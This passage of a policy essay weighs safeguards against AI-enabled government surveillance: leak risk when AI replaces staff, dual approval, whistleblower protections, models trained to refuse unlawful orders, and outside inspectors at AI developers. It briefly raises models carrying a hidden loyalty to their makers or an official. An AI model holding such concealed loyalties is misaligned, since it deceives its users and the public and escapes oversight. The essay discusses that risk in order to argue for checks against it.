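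Their argument concerns the violent or illegal seizure of a government, which needs far more capable AI than domestic surveillance does. But the number of people matters in surveillance too. According to Just Security, the Army had about 1,500 agents watching civilians during the Vietnam War. Suppose each had a one in 1,000 chance of going to the press in any year. The chance that at least one would do so is:

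1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78 per cent

If 15 people with a language model did the same work, the figure would be about 1.5 per cent. The true figures would differ, because people don't decide independently and agencies choose discreet people for secret work, but they would still change in the same direction.

The record does not suggest that staff often refuse to take part. FBI offices proposed thousands of actions under COINTELPRO, and the programme was exposed only through a burglary by outsiders. Staff were a safeguard mainly because they might leak, a risk that small programmes such as SHAMROCK largely avoided.

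Congress could restore some of that risk by requiring two people from different offices to approve any AI search about residents. It could also protect employees, including those at AI companies, who refuse an unlawful search or report one. The Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* describes a small step, a provision that would protect whistleblowers' right to bring complaints to Congress promptly. But the legislators who hear these complaints may not be able to act on them. Senator Rockefeller knew about the NSA's warrantless interception in 2003, and all he could do was write a letter and keep a copy.

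Developers could also train the systems to refuse some orders. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should respond to court orders and legislation instead of blindly obeying, with a judge or legal panel perhaps holding an "off switch". These refusals might partly replace those of soldiers. But whoever trains the system would have a great deal of influence over what it refuses, and the appeals court in Washington has already treated Claude's refusals as part of a security risk.

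### Inspectors inside AI developers

Before 1973 even the head of the Justice Department's criminal division did not know of the NSA's watch lists, so few people outside the agencies involved could question them.

AI developers have begun to give outsiders inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside groups, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

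Inspectors like these could check that a model sold to the government has no hidden loyalty to its makers or to an official, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider one of the main dangers. They could also report when a customer asks for a version that refuses fewer requests. But METR has access because Anthropic invited it, while bank examiners have a legal right to inspect. Inspectors at the developer also cannot see how an agency uses a model on a classified network, just as inspecting the factory that made the NSA's computers in the 1960s would not have shown how the NSA used them. The agencies need their own inspectors, with access to the logs and a duty to report to Congress.

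### Competing with a rival that has no such limits

An authoritarian rival will not adopt any of these safeguards. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Pete Hegseth promised in January to judge AI models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

The best case for his concern comes from Amodei, who refused his terms. Amodei expects that a data centre may soon hold the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, and that a country could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture and intelligence. He compares a country with such AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. If that is right, a short delay could decide the contest, and the people of the losing country could lose all their liberties instead of some of their privacy. Truman's planners reasoned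 similarly about containing the Soviet Union.

Some of the rival's agents will also be inside the country. Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg lived in countries they spied on, and a model barred from reading residents' messages might miss a similar spy. The Spokesman-Review reports that government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind without "open-source" data about adversaries, which brokers sell mixed with data about everyone else.

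Whether these safeguards would weaken a democracy against its rivals depends on what it would have to give up. Amodei's Marines get none of their advantage from reading their own citizens' messages, and past searches for enemies at home found little. Few of the tips from the NSA's warrantless interception helped to find terrorists, and there is little sign that the loyalty boards caught any spies. Fuchs and Rosenberg came to light because codebreakers read Soviet messages, which every safeguard described here would allow.

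Better AI could raise the yield, since a model may detect what a clerk or a loyalty board could not. Past figures cannot settle this part of the objection. But when a model finds a real lead in foreign traffic, investigators also have something to show a judge, so a warrant rule would hinder them least when their evidence was strongest.

Turning security powers inward can also weaken a country against its rivals. The investigations of scientists' ties to China, for example, seem to have slowed American research. Duffy similarly argues that American AI sells partly because buyers trust the companies to be free of government pressure. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, defends its members and requires them all to reject AI-powered repression. His company, Anthropic, would profit from the export controls he recommends, so his account of the race deserves close examination.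 That doesn't affect his point that allies have more reason to join a coalition that won't use AI against its own people.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* instead attacks the premise. It argues that China's repression is a strange reason to build American weapons, since Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's AI. This reply is weaker, because Amodei's military argument would hold even if China treated its own people well.

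The objection is strongest against rules that slow work abroad, such as the advance approval that Senator Gillibrand's bill would require for some military cyber operations. Congress can answer much of it by letting officials act before getting approval in an emergency. FISA already allows this for wiretaps if the government applies to the court within seven days.
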